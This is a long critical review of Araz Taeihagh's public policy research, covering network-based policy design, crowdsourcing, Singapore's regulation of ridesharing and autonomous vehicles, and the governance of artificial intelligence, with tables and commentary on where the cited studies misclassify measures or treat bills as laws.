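# Araz Taeihagh on governing AI and emerging technologies from Singapore

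## Policy design, crowdsourcing and ridesharing, 2007 to 2018

Araz Taeihagh, a public policy scholar at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore (NUS), studies how governments handle the risks of new technologies, from ride-hailing apps and driverless cars to artificial intelligence. Taeihagh repeatedly advises governments to regulate a new technology early, in steps they can revise, and with the public involved.

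Taeihagh first worked on policy design, which means deliberately choosing and combining policy measures to reach stated goals, and moved from there to technology governance. Governance means all the ways a society steers an activity, including laws, standards, guidelines, funding and agreements with private actors.

Araz Taeihagh has a background in engineering. An older GovLab profile, *Araz Taeihagh*, lists a first degree in process engineering from Sharif University of Technology, a master's from Chalmers University of Technology and more than ten years of work with engineering firms. Taeihagh began a doctorate at Oxford in 2007 and passed the final examination in December 2011. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's faculty page, *TAEIHAGH, Araz*, lists a postdoctoral post at the University of New South Wales from 2012 to 2014, a faculty post at Singapore Management University from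 2015 to 2017, and a post at NUS from January 2018. Taeihagh also sat on the scientific committee for governance of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, from 2023 to 2025. The faculty page gives the rank of assistant professor, but NUS was using associate professor by August 2026.

### Policy measures as a network

Taeihagh's (2011) doctoral thesis, *A Novel Approach for the Development of Policies for Socio-Technical Systems*, applied ideas from process design, the branch of engineering that plans chemical plants, to policy. It addressed the practical problem of governments having too many options. One study of transport and climate in London listed over 120 possible measures, and a British project on walking and cycling listed 142, but officials with little time tend to look at only a handful.

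A common aid is multi-criteria decision analysis. An analyst scores every measure on criteria such as cost and effectiveness, weights the criteria and adds up the results. This treats each measure as if it stood alone, which is often false. Taeihagh, Givoni and Bañares-Alcántara (2013), in *Which policy first?*, kept the scoring but added the dependencies. The analyst takes the measures two at a time and decides which of five relations, if any, holds between them:

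- *Precondition*: measure B must be in place before measure A can succeed.
- *Facilitation*: A works better once B is in place, though A could go ahead without it. Fourteen other measures would help a Paris-style cycle-hire scheme in this way.
- *Synergy*: each measure makes the other work better.
- *Potential contradiction*: the two pull against each other in some circumstances. On-road cycle paths had this relation with four other measures.
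- *Contradiction*: the two always conflict.

The answers go into a square table with one row and one column per measure. The table can be drawn as a network, with measures as nodes and the relations between them as links. The analyst then ranks the measures again, this time adding the cost, delay and difficulty of each measure's preconditions to the measure's own.

Taeihagh (2017), in *Network-centric policy design*, writes the score of measure k as:

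S(k) = Σ (over criteria where high is good) wⱼ · cₖⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢⱼ + Σ (over criteria where low is good) wⱼ · (1/cₖⱼ) / Σᵢ (1/cᵢⱼ)

Here cₖⱼ is the measure's score on criterion j, wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and the sums over i cover all the measures. Effectiveness belongs in the first half and cost in the second. In the walking-and-cycling study, cost and total effect each had a weight of 40%, and implementation time had a weight of 20%.

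Five of the 38 measures in that study show what the network changes. The ranks are for performance, with 1 the best.

| Measure | Needs first | Rank alone | Rank with preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-wide 20 mph limit | nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Ring-fenced funds for walking and cycling | nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Core walking and cycling network | ring-fenced funds | 20 | 19 |
| Car-free housing | core network, route maintenance, accessible public transport, car sharing | 5 | 22 |
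| Delivery hours for freight | shared neighbourhood deliveries | 9 | 33 |

Considered alone, car-free housing is cheap and effective, and it ties with ring-fenced funds. But it requires four other measures, two of which are expensive. If low cost counts as 1, medium as 3 and high as 5, car-free housing scores 1 by itself and 17 with its preconditions. The core network in turn depends on the ring-fenced money, so the sensible order is funds, then network, then housing. Another reason to start with ring-fencing is that it makes nine other measures work better.

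The ranking counts the full cost of a measure's preconditions but not their benefits, which Taeihagh and colleagues found too hard to quantify. Car-free housing ranks 22nd, but that is probably too low for a city that already wants route maintenance and the core network, since it would pay for them only once. Both scored high on effectiveness themselves. The ranking is better for choosing a first step than for judging a whole package. It also leaves out facilitation and synergy, which the analyst has to read off the network maps.

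The results are limited by thin inputs. One of the three co-authors acted as the expert who cut the list to 38, a group of three agreed on the relations, and the co-authors set the criterion weights using their own judgement. They offered the case as an illustration and wrote that the method's usefulness in the field still needed testing. Taeihagh later reported that the rankings held up in a simulation with 10,000 runs that put random errors into the relations. That makes an occasional misjudged relation less of a concern, but it doesn't show whether a city that followed the ranking would end up with more cyclists.

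By 2017 the network had become the core of a larger design system. Software agents assembled packages of measures from it, and users could see how adding or removing a measure changed a package's performance and complexity. They could also delete a measure to see which others failed as a result. Taeihagh proposed using the same kind of network to repair old policies, where governments have added new measures to existing ones or changed the goal without changing the measures. This work requires staff with strong analytical skills, and governments differ greatly in how many they have.

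### Crowds as a source of judgement

The method also requires a lot of expert opinion. Thirty-eight measures make 703 pairs to classify, and the full list of 142 would make just over 10,000. As one remedy, Taeihagh proposed crowdsourcing, in which an organisation uses an online platform to gather ideas, labour or opinions from many people. Crowds might help to list and describe measures, classify the links between them and judge the finished policy.

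Taeihagh (2017), in *Crowdsourcing*, distinguished three types. In a virtual labour market, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people do small tasks for small payments, mostly anonymously. In tournament crowdsourcing, an organisation offers a prize for solving a problem, as on the data-science site Kaggle. This attracts a smaller and more specialised crowd. Open collaboration relies on unpaid volunteers, who contribute through wikis or social media.

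The study then matched the types to the stages of policymaking. The early stages are setting the agenda, defining the problem and formulating a policy, and the late stages are implementing, enforcing and evaluating it.

| Type | Possible early uses | Possible late uses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual labour market | surveys, census-taking, hired consultants | spotting untaxed property in aerial photographs, monitoring polls |
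| Tournament | small competitions to collect information | research prizes, contests to evaluate a programme |
| Open collaboration | online committees, comments on white papers, help in drafting standards | evidence for hearings, public feedback on results |

Most of these entries are possible uses. Taeihagh reports that an earlier review of the research, *The Fundamentals of Policy Crowdsourcing* (Prpić, Taeihagh and Melton, 2015), found much narrower actual use, mainly open collaboration for agenda-setting, problem definition and evaluation. Governments and researchers had barely tried crowdsourcing in policy design, the stage where the network method needed it.

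Taeihagh doubted that crowdsourcing was a policy tool at all, because nearly every kind of government tool could make some use of crowds. He wrote that "if crowdsourcing enables doing everything perhaps it does nothing by itself", and settled on calling it a "technological enabler", something that makes participation faster and easier. This seems right, and it means that officials can't follow the advice about involving the public just by opening a platform, because involvement depends on what they do with the replies.

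Two cases in the article support this. A British research council asked the public to name a ship, disliked the winner, "Boaty McBoatface", and chose another name. Similar joke names then appeared in other naming campaigns. Finland's environment ministry did better when it crowdsourced rules for off-road snowmobiles and all-terrain vehicles. It asked people first for problems and then for solutions, and had citizens and experts evaluate the proposals together. Other limits are harder to remove through better design. Organised groups can hijack a campaign, and anonymity can hide who is speaking. A government can also pay or recruit crowds to censor and to spread misleading information, and the article lists both among the applications of crowdsourcing. Quality is hard to maintain as numbers grow, and workers may face low pay and little security.

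### Ridesharing in Singapore

Paid crowd work overlaps with the sharing economy, marketplaces where individuals share or exchange assets they don't fully use. Some scholars distinguish the two by whether the work happens online or in person. Ridesharing is in-person work, and it gave Taeihagh a case in which a government had to respond to a platform that was already operating.

Li, Taeihagh and de Jong (2018), in *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing*, studied how Singapore handled Uber and its regional rival Grab from January 2013 to January 2018. They examined technological risks, meaning the possible social, economic and physical harms that worry citizens when a society adopts a technology. They found five: loss of privacy, unsafe drivers or cars, damage to the taxi trade, unclear liability after accidents, and the effects of automation. They drew on seven interviews, press coverage,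 parliamentary debates and the website of the regulator, the Land Transport Authority.

From earlier writing on risk they drew five strategies that a government can follow, and they found all five in Singapore.

- *No response*: the government takes no specific action, often because it doesn't yet understand the technology. Uber and Grab ran without special rules until late 2014.
- *Prevention*: the government tries to eliminate the risk, if need be by prohibiting the technology. In June 2016 the regulator told Grab that its paid carpooling across the Malaysian border did not fit Singapore's rules.
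- *Control*: the government accepts some risk and uses formal rules to hold it at an acceptable level. A 2015 law made taxi-booking platforms with more than 20 participating taxis register, with fines of up to $10,000 or six months in prison for operating without a certificate. A later licence required private-hire drivers to pass medical and background checks and a ten-hour course.
- *Toleration*: the government prepares the system to keep working under change, for instance by developing alternatives or reforming existing policy. Singapore dropped a rule on minimum daily mileage for taxis so that they could compete. It also set up a five-year regulatory sandbox for driverless cars, a limited trial under special rules while the regulator watches.
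- *Adaptation*: the government builds up the capacity to adjust, through learning by doing, negotiation and public participation. In late 2015 a minister led a review that consulted commuters, taxi drivers, taxi firms and the platforms.

Another coder could easily sort the same events differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting one company, PAIR Taxi, over its fares might be both prevention and control. They class limits on where and when driverless cars could run as control, but the sandbox from the same set of trials as toleration. Their definition of toleration includes reform, yet they class the new driver licence as control even though their chronology lists it under reforms. The cross-border ban was also only partial, since Grab ran the service as a free three-week trial. Li and colleagues give no rule for cases that fit more than one category. The scheme, which they describe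 as a heuristic, works well enough for laying out what a government did, but counting strategies or comparing countries by them would need firmer rules and more than one coder.

The same looseness affects the study's main conclusion, that adaptation is the better approach. Singapore used all five strategies, several of them together, and the study doesn't measure whether any of them reduced a given risk or compare Singapore with another city. Its account of how well officials listened to taxi drivers also relies heavily on two of the seven interviewees, both government officials. Li and colleagues cite quick corrections by the companies as a sign that engagement worked, including Uber's repair of 1,220 defective rental cars within about two weeks in August 2017. But those two weeks began when the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Uber had knowingly rented out recalled vehicles, so press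 exposure explains the repairs at least as well.

The timeline gives mixed support for early regulation. Nearly two years passed between Uber's first trials and the first rules for booking platforms. Singapore's later steps fit the rest of the advice better. It regulated platforms, held consultations, regulated drivers and then gave taxis relief, with each step responding to complaints about the previous arrangement. Li and colleagues warn against copying the model directly, because Singapore is small, its government is unusually able to plan and carry out policy, and its officials can find out fairly easily what citizens want.

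Taeihagh and co-authors then widened the work in two directions. Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020), now joined by Andreas Klinke, turned from ridesharing to risk in general with *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, published in a 2021 issue of *Risk Analysis*. They argued that public policy scholars had no comprehensive overview or shared understanding of how governments cope with risks, and looked for common elements in existing accounts on which to build a framework. In *Governance of the Risks of Ridesharing in Southeast Asia*, Icasiano and Taeihagh extended the case study beyond Singapore to the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, and added congestion, employment, competition and lost tax revenue to the list of concerns. By then Taeihagh had also applied the five strategies to driverless cars, where governments had the chance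 to act before the technology was in general use.

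## Governing autonomous vehicles, 2018 to 2023

Taeihagh's main studies of autonomous vehicles (AVs) concern levels 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' five-level scale, where the software does all the driving. Only a level 5 vehicle can drive itself in every environment. Between 2018 and 2023, Taeihagh and three co-authors compared how governments were preparing for such vehicles, examined the software that makes driving decisions, and studied Singapore's trials.

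### Nine jurisdictions compared

In *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), Taeihagh and Lim applied the five risk strategies from the ridesharing study to Australia, China, the EU, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They chose these places because most AV development was happening there. *Transport Reviews* published the article online in 2018 and in print in 2019, and it won a best-paper award in 2020.

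Taeihagh and Hazel Si Min Lim, a colleague at the same school, first searched academic databases for research since 2000 on the risks of AVs, pairing terms such as "driverless" with words like "insurance", "hackers" and "surveillance". They then looked for government action by combining AV terms with the name of each place and words such as "regulation", "bill" and "law". They used news stories and policy documents to fill the gaps. They identified five risks: accidents, unclear liability, loss of privacy, hacking, and harm to existing industries and their workers.

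Taeihagh and Lim's main finding was that most governments had avoided strict measures because they wanted to attract AV development. Most responses were non-binding guidelines, councils or working groups. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked manufacturers for a voluntary safety assessment. Britain's code of practice for testing had no legal force. They also found that most governments had not responded to the risk of job losses, although one simulation suggested that Berlin's taxi fleet could shrink to a tenth of its size. A few governments, including Singapore's, had begun programmes to retrain workers.

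The finding holds best for rules written specifically for AVs. The article's summary table has 36 entries, covering every risk except the one to industry. Twenty-three include no response or "light control", a label for guidelines and other mild steps. Twelve include full control, but nine of those concern privacy or cybersecurity, where governments mostly relied on laws that covered all kinds of data and computer systems.

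### Who pays after a crash

In an ordinary crash, the driver is usually mainly responsible. When software is driving, the fault could lie with the manufacturer, a software supplier, or a passenger who failed to take over, and an injured person may have to work out which before anyone pays. Taeihagh and Lim compared the nine responses to this problem.

| Jurisdiction | Measure that Taeihagh and Lim reported | Their code |
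|---|---|---|
| UK | a bill making the insurer pay the victim first | toleration |
| Germany | a law of June 2017 dividing liability between driver and manufacturer, plus voluntary ethical guidelines | light control, control |
| Singapore | a 2017 amendment exempting trials from rules that hold a human driver responsible | light control |
| Australia | a timetable for reviewing driving and injury-insurance law by 2018 | light control |
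| Japan | police recommendations, with remote operators answerable for their mistakes and manufacturers for defects | light control |
| US | federal government leaves the matter to the states | no response |
| EU | proposals for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | no response |
| China | no stated position | no response |
| South Korea | no stated position | no response |

Suppose a software failure makes a self-driving car hit a cyclist. Under the British plan, the car's insurer compensates the cyclist first, and any dispute with the manufacturer comes afterwards. Germany's law makes the manufacturer responsible if the system was in charge and failed, so someone must first establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The law therefore requires a black box that records the whole journey. The law also doubled the existing limits on liability. Taeihagh and Lim pointed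 out that it did not define how much time a driver should have to take back control, and that it left unclear who owns the black-box data.

The article classifies the UK's approach as toleration because its bill covered many different accident scenarios, and Germany's as control because its law was less clear. But both governments were using formal rules to manage a risk, which is how the article defines control. Their rules differ in how detailed they are, which is a weak basis for assigning them to separate strategies. The distinction is also unclear elsewhere in the article, which gives compulsory contingency plans as an example of toleration but Singapore's compulsory accident-mitigation plans as an example of control.

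"Light control" is even harder to apply because it isn't one of the five strategies the article defines. It covers a change to Singapore's statute, Japanese police recommendations and an Australian timetable. "No response" is almost as broad. On liability, it covers China and South Korea, which had announced no position, but also the European Union, where members of the European Parliament had proposed an insurance scheme, and the United States, where most states had begun revising their legal definitions. Taeihagh and Lim also label South Korea "no response" on safety, although they report that it had amended its vehicle law to set conditions for AV test licences.

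### Bills counted as laws

More seriously, the article treats two American bills and one British bill as law, but according to legislative records, none of the three was enacted.

Taeihagh and Lim describe the SPY Car Act as new US legislation protecting driving data, and rely mainly on it to code the US response on privacy and cybersecurity as "control". According to the record of the U.S. Congress (2017), a senator introduced the bill on 21 March 2017 and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day, but it went no further. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.680 in Other Congresses* lists versions from 2015 and 2019 that also did not get past committee. Without the bill, the article's evidence of federal action on cybersecurity is voluntary guidelines and research inside NHTSA, which would be light control. The article cites no other federal measure on privacy, so the code there should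 be no response.

The SELF DRIVE Act would have stopped states from setting their own AV standards unless these were identical to the federal ones. Taeihagh and Lim wrote that the Act had clarified the division of powers in late 2017. The House of Representatives passed it, but LegiScan's *US HB3388* (2017) records that it died in a Senate committee. The article's safety code for the United States still holds because it rests on NHTSA's voluntary guidance. However, the bill's failure removes the main support for the article's remark that federal power was growing at the states' expense.

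Taeihagh and Lim call HC Bill 143, the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill, the UK's new law on liability, but the bill did not become law. The UK Parliament return for the 2016–17 session lists it among the bills that stopped at committee stage. The law firm Kennedys explained in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2018) that it fell because of a general election and that the government introduced a replacement. The replacement received Royal Assent on 19 July 2018, less than four weeks after the journal accepted their article.

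That law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, follows the principle Taeihagh and Lim described. The insurer pays for the damage and can then claim against anyone else who is liable, such as a manufacturer. A policy may exclude an insured person's own losses if that person made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical for safety. These provisions took effect only on 21 April 2021 and apply only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. When the Act passed, no vehicle on public roads met its definition of self-driving, according to Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars insurance laws receive Royal Assent* (2018).

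These corrections strengthen the article's main finding, since governments had adopted even fewer binding measures than it reported. But they undermine its comparison between countries. The US goes from one of the most active governments on data protection to one of the least, and only Germany had enacted a law dividing liability for AV crashes. The search used both "bill" and "law" as keywords, which may have caused the confusion between them. A government looking for a model to copy would need to check whether each measure in the table came into force.

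### Data, bias and driving decisions

AVs collect a lot of data to drive safely, and this data creates risks to privacy and security. Lim and Taeihagh examined these two risks in a separate study, *Autonomous Vehicles for Smart and Sustainable Cities* (2018).

The *Transport Reviews* article explains how privacy and hacking risks arise. Location data can identify someone even after a company has removed the names, because people's movement patterns are distinctive. A black box helps to establish the cause of a crash, but a company could sell its records to insurers, who might use them against the driver. It is unclear whether passengers in a shared robotaxi should expect the privacy of a car or the surveillance of a public place. Hackers can break into a vehicle's computer through a wireless connection, as two security researchers had already done to control the engine and brakes of a Jeep.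 They can also deceive the sensors without breaking in, by sending false satellite positions, aiming bright lights at the cameras or interfering with the radar.

Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, moved on to how the vehicle uses its data. Perception software builds a picture of the surroundings. Decision-making software picks a route, then a manoeuvre such as overtaking, then an exact path. Control software turns the path into steering angles and speeds. In a related conference paper, *An examination of discrimination and safety and liability risks* (2019), Lim and Taeihagh traced four ways in which this process can produce unsafe or unfair results:

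- *Bias*: if the training data under-represents a group, the software may classify its members less accurately. Designers may also let the software use age, gender or body size when it tries to minimise total harm, which can shift risk towards some groups.
- *Ethical rules*: a rule to minimise total harm can keep placing the risk on the same people, and the vehicle may not have time to compute every outcome. A ranked list of duties avoids that calculation, but the duties can conflict, and words like "safe" are difficult to program. A vehicle with no permitted option might simply stop where it is.
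- *Commercial incentives*: manufacturers sell to passengers, so they have a reason to protect passengers at the expense of others. A company could also keep its liability costs level by making cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.
- *Technical limits*: buildings block satellite signals, and cameras struggle in bad weather. Laser sensors are more accurate but expensive.

Much of the debate about AV ethics uses the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must choose between hitting one person and hitting five. Lim and Taeihagh note that this assumes the outcomes are certain, whereas a real vehicle must act on probabilities. Ordinary driving also distributes risk, as when a vehicle decides how much room to leave a cyclist. Germany's voluntary guidelines put human life first, reject choices based on personal characteristics and keep self-learning software out of safety-critical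 functions. The last of these would severely restrict AVs that learn to drive from data.

The two papers collect possible causes from other research. They don't measure how often any AV on the road treats one group worse than another, and their example of rich and poor districts is hypothetical. This evidence is enough to justify asking manufacturers for tests and explanations, but a regulator can't use it to tell which of the four problems is largest. Lim and Taeihagh found that most of the governments they surveyed had begun to address safety, but few had done much about discrimination or liability.

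### Singapore's sandbox

Singapore had gone further than most in writing rules for trials. In *Adaptive and experimental governance in the implementation of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Si Ying Tan and Taeihagh followed the country's policy on autonomous vehicles from 2013 to 2018, using laws, news reports and interviews with at least 20 people. They published the final study in 2021 as *Adaptive governance of autonomous vehicles*.

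The government began by forming a 17-member committee of officials, academics and industry leaders in 2014. In January 2015 the Land Transport Authority announced a six-kilometre test route in the one-north business park. The start-up nuTonomy launched a driverless taxi trial there in August 2016, in partnership with the authority. That October one of its cars collided with a lorry. The company paused the trial, blamed a software fault and resumed within about a month. Meanwhile, the authorities expanded the test routes.

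In February 2017 Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act, which until then had assumed that every vehicle had a human driver. The amendment let the transport minister limit where and when trials took place, set standards for vehicles and demand data from the companies. Detailed rules followed in August. Companies had to:

- carry liability insurance or deposit at least $1.5 million
- install a data recorder, and keep the records for three years after their authorisation expired
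- report malfunctions that led to incidents, and any accident causing injury or death
- maintain their vehicles properly, or pay a fine

Together, the amendment and the rules created a five-year regulatory sandbox. Afterwards, the government would either pass a permanent law or extend the sandbox.

Within the sandbox, the authority loosens restrictions on a vehicle in stages. The vehicle must pass a safety assessment before it goes on the road, and its developer must have a plan for dealing with accidents. A human driver stays on board by default, but the authority can waive this once it is satisfied that the vehicle is competent. As its performance improves, the vehicle may use more complicated roads. The authority also worked with other agencies on technical guidelines covering functional safety, cybersecurity checks, a common format for sharing data and how AVs should apply the highway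 code.

Tan and Taeihagh call this strategy both pre-emptive and responsive. The insurance, data and testing requirements and a 2018 programme to retrain transport workers all came before any large-scale deployment. The staged permissions and temporary rules make the strategy responsive, because they let regulators use what they learn from each trial. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy later described Taeihagh's "adaptive governance" similarly, as a flexible and experimental approach that allows innovation within limits.

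Singapore's regulation of autonomous vehicles was "pre-emptive" only with respect to mass deployment. Cars had been on public test routes for about two years, and one had crashed, before Parliament changed the law. Tan and Taeihagh also found little public discussion of the risks during the first wave of trials. Singapore still acted earlier than it did with Uber and Grab, which were already commercial services when it began to regulate them.

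The papers classify the sandbox differently. Li and colleagues had called it toleration, but Taeihagh and Lim classified the same 2017 reforms as control. Tan and Taeihagh also classified them as control, but later in their paper they cited the sandbox as evidence of an adaptive spirit. They also describe it as non-binding, although its rules include compulsory insurance and fines. "Temporary" would be more accurate. The difference matters to a government that wants to copy the sandbox, because Singapore kept binding duties on companies while leaving itself free to change them.

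### Doubts about the sandbox, and its position in 2026

Some of Tan and Taeihagh's interviewees thought the framework left too much undecided. AV developers wanted clearer safety rules. Others said the general data protection law needed strengthening and the general cybersecurity law did not suit small AV companies, which buy key components from other firms. One expert expected the liability rules to fail as the technology grew more complex, and wanted a set procedure for deciding whether a technical fault or a security breach had caused a crash.

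Tan and Taeihagh answer that the regulations will change as the trials produce lessons, and that the technical guidelines will fill some of the gaps. This is a fair reply on technical standards, where early rules could easily lock in the wrong design, but it is less convincing on liability. Someone injured in an accident needs to know who pays for it, and a better rule in five years won't help them.

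The Land Transport Authority also had conflicting roles. It was nuTonomy's partner in the taxi trial, and after the collision it investigated the company together with the traffic police. Tan and Taeihagh treat the government's close relations with industry as a strength, and those relations probably helped officials learn quickly. But a regulator that wants a trial to succeed has a reason to be lenient, and they don't test for leniency.

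Pande and Taeihagh (2023) asked whether Singapore's provisional regulations for drones, AVs and robots were enough, examining operational, legal, economic, social and ethical problems. Because so many parties were helping to write the rules, they argued, the government needed to act as a steward and coordinate their work into robust regulation, an approach that puts more weight on state leadership than on experiment.

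Singapore's timetable is a further test of the claim, made in the 2021 study's title, that adaptive governance is "accelerating the adoption" of disruptive technologies. In 2017 the authority planned driverless buses and shuttles for Punggol, a residential town, from 2022. The transport company ComfortDelGro opened its autonomous shuttles there to the general public only on 22 June 2026, after two months of carrying invited passengers (Wong, *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol*, 2026). Grab planned to open an on-demand service in the town in the last quarter of that year, with commercial fares (CNA, *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol*, 2026). Punggol's vehicles still had safety operators on board in September. The delay may be due more to the technology than to the rules, but it does not support the claim that the sandbox sped up adoption.

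In early November 2026, a Grab vehicle testing a new route nearly hit a schoolgirl, and the Land Transport Authority (LTA) told the company to pause some of its testing (CNA, *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss*, 2026). Tan and Taeihagh had found no use of prevention in Singapore's AV policy up to 2018. The LTA's order fits that category, since Taeihagh and Lim's example of prevention is a temporary ban on testing certain routes. Residents CNA interviewed were worried after two near misses but open to the trials continuing.

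The authority published its first report on AV safety and deployment the following month. The report listed seven incidents and no injuries or deaths, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report on safety* (2026). Regular public reporting would help outsiders check whether the rules improve with experience, especially if readers can compare the number of incidents with the distance driven.

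Singapore still has no permanent AV law. Baey Yam Keng, a minister of state for transport, said in October 2026 that the government aimed to introduce an AV bill in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026). That would be ten years after Parliament created a sandbox that was meant to last five years.

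## A general account of regulating AI, 2020 to 2022

Ridesharing and driverless cars gave regulators many of the same problems: unclear liability, threats to jobs and privacy, and companies that knew far more than the officials overseeing them. Between 2020 and 2022, Taeihagh and several co-authors tried to explain these problems for fast-changing technologies in general and for AI in particular.

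### Why regulation falls behind

Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett (2021), in *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies*, asked whether general principles could guide governments while a technology is still changing and its direction is unclear. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's brief of the same title on the article, regulators face a "pacing problem" because technology changes faster than the rules. By the time a rule takes effect, the product may work differently or serve another purpose. Technologies such as AI are also so complex that neither officials nor the public can easily get accurate information about them.

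Companies may have this information but prefer not to share it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a paper in economic theory, points out that scientists and private labs are often best placed to learn early about a technology's harms. But they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report what they believe. The paper arrives at a form of regulation resembling a sandbox. This result supports Taeihagh's preference for trials, since a regulator who watches a technology in use depends less on the developer's word.

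The brief recommends "substantive" tools, such as licences and standards, for known risks, and "procedural" tools, such as consultation, for risks that are still emerging. It gives no test for when a risk is understood well enough to need a binding rule. A government that consults for too long will fall behind again. The brief calls this mix of tools "hybrid", but in Taeihagh's work on AI, hybrid governance means regulation shared between the state and private or civil bodies.

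### The argument about AI

Taeihagh's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) introduced a special issue of the journal *Policy and Society* that grew out of a workshop in August 2019. The article synthesises other people's research and presents no new data.

Several of the risks the article names were familiar from autonomous vehicles. AI systems can fail in situations their training did not cover, and users who see automated decisions as objective may stop paying attention. A system can discriminate even after its designers remove race or gender from the data, because it can infer them from other variables. The article also covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and personalisation software that narrows the information people see. It predicted that automation would hit routine, middle-skilled work hardest and spare much of engineering and science. That forecast looks weaker now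 that AI models write software.

The article gives three reasons why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an AI system's decisions. Suppose, for example, that a bank's software refuses someone a loan.

- *Opacity*: the engineers may be unable to explain the refusal, and a more explainable system may be less accurate. The developer may also keep the software secret to protect it from rivals and hackers. European data protection law requires explanations, but most applicants lack the expertise to use one.
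- *Unpredictability*: a small change in the application might have produced a different answer. The developer can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the error.
- *Scattered data*: the applicant's records may have passed through several organisations with incompatible systems, which makes it hard to tell who caused the mistake.

AI is hard to regulate with ordinary law. Regulators who don't understand a technology tend to write vague rules. Legislators may also leave programmers' duties vague on purpose so companies can experiment, but this makes it easier for programmers to avoid responsibility.

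Many governments and industry bodies have turned to soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that create expectations but are not directly enforceable. Soft law is quicker to revise, but companies can ignore it, and guidelines for different sectors may conflict. Large technology companies also lobby governments and sit on the expert groups that advise them. Because regulators need these companies' expertise, they risk regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

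### Ways forward, and their limits

Taeihagh's first proposal concerns framing, meaning how policymakers describe a problem and which values they put first. He notes that researchers had said little about framing as part of AI governance. He wants the public to debate the framing, and he wants it to avoid amplifying fears. These aims can conflict, since a government could dismiss an inconvenient public worry as exaggerated.

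Taeihagh also proposes adaptive governance, the step-by-step rule-making that Singapore used for autonomous vehicles. Besides sandboxes, the article's examples include guidelines written with the people affected and laws that require regular risk assessments. Hybrid governance can take several forms. In co-regulation, the state and industry share the work of making and enforcing rules. In enforced self-regulation, companies write their own rules and a regulator enforces them. In meta-regulation, the regulator checks how well companies police themselves.

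Di Porto and Zuppetta's article in the special issue shows why the state's role matters. European rules made online platforms disclose how their AI systems handled personal data, but took no account of whether consumers and small businesses could understand the disclosures. Di Porto and Zuppetta wanted regulators to step in, involve both platforms and consumers, and have disclosures adapted to their readers.

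Taeihagh accepts that hybrid governance requires continual attention to the balance of power between public and private bodies. But the article never fully resolves a tension between its diagnosis and its remedies. It warns that companies dominate soft law, yet it lists soft law made with stakeholders as a form of adaptive governance and says that adaptive and hybrid governance reduce the government's control over resources. If companies already know more than regulators, giving them a larger role could make regulatory capture worse. The proposals would be safer with minimum legal requirements, such as reporting accidents and giving inspectors access to data.

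The last proposal is to write rules into the technology itself. A robot's camera could blur faces automatically, or its software could delete recordings after a set period. This works for rules that a programmer can state exactly, but many legal and ethical rules have exceptions that require judgement. A company could also alter the encoded rule without outsiders noticing.

The article says researchers still needed to study how such frameworks could work in practice. This remained a problem five years later. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposed an adaptive model for governments, with regular revision and controls that vary with the level of risk, but acknowledged that the model was untested.

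### Narrow AI and the article's reception

Taeihagh limited the article to narrow AI, which performs specific tasks such as playing chess or recognising speech. Most successful AI systems at the time were of this kind. Companies have since released general-purpose models that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions.

The change weakens the article's advice to consider AI decisions in the context of each application. A transport regulator can limit a driverless car to a few roads and watch what happens. A comparable trial is much harder to set up for a model that millions of people can use for almost anything, and the company that builds it may not know how people will use it.

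The article's account of the regulator's position has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of general-purpose AI still keep much of their information private, that legal liability for many harms remains unclear, and that governance can be slow to adapt. In November 2025, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy said Singapore was applying to AI the adaptive approach it had first tested on transport. Taeihagh also addressed generative AI in a special issue that year.

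EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed 23 citations of Taeihagh's article on a page updated on 25 February 2026. It counts only works in its own database, so the full number is probably higher. Kaushik (2021), summarising the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, called its path for governments "very feasible and pragmatic". That seems too generous, since Taeihagh asks in the article for evidence on how to put the proposals into practice.

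### Care robots in Singapore

In an in-depth case study for the special issue, *Governing the adoption of robotics and autonomous systems in long-term care*, Tan and Taeihagh (2020) examined how Singapore was introducing robots to meet the needs of an ageing population. They reviewed robots already in use and possible future ones, considered the risks to users, society and the economy, and assessed how the government's choice of strategy influenced its response.

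Many of the risks were the same as those of autonomous vehicles, but using machines in care also raised questions about patients' autonomy and dignity, trust, social justice, and whether a machine can be responsible for a moral choice.

A robot that stops a frail resident from walking towards a staircase may prevent a fall, but it also restricts the resident's freedom. The same robot might give the resident more freedom elsewhere, because relatives and staff know that the resident is being monitored. Taeihagh noted in the AI article that researchers had not yet worked out how to balance these effects. Accident figures alone can't settle the question, so a care regulator would need to ask residents what they want as well as test the robot.

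By this point, precaution had been added to the five strategies from the ridesharing study. It usually means acting against a risk before the evidence is conclusive. Tan and Taeihagh also considered the government's policy capacity, meaning its skills and resources for making and carrying out policy. Capacity could help explain why two governments respond differently to the same robot. But a study of one country can't show how much capacity matters, because it doesn't include a government with less of it for comparison.

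As with autonomous vehicles, Singapore's government was promoting assistive and surgical robots while also having to regulate them. It supported the robots partly to deal with labour shortages.

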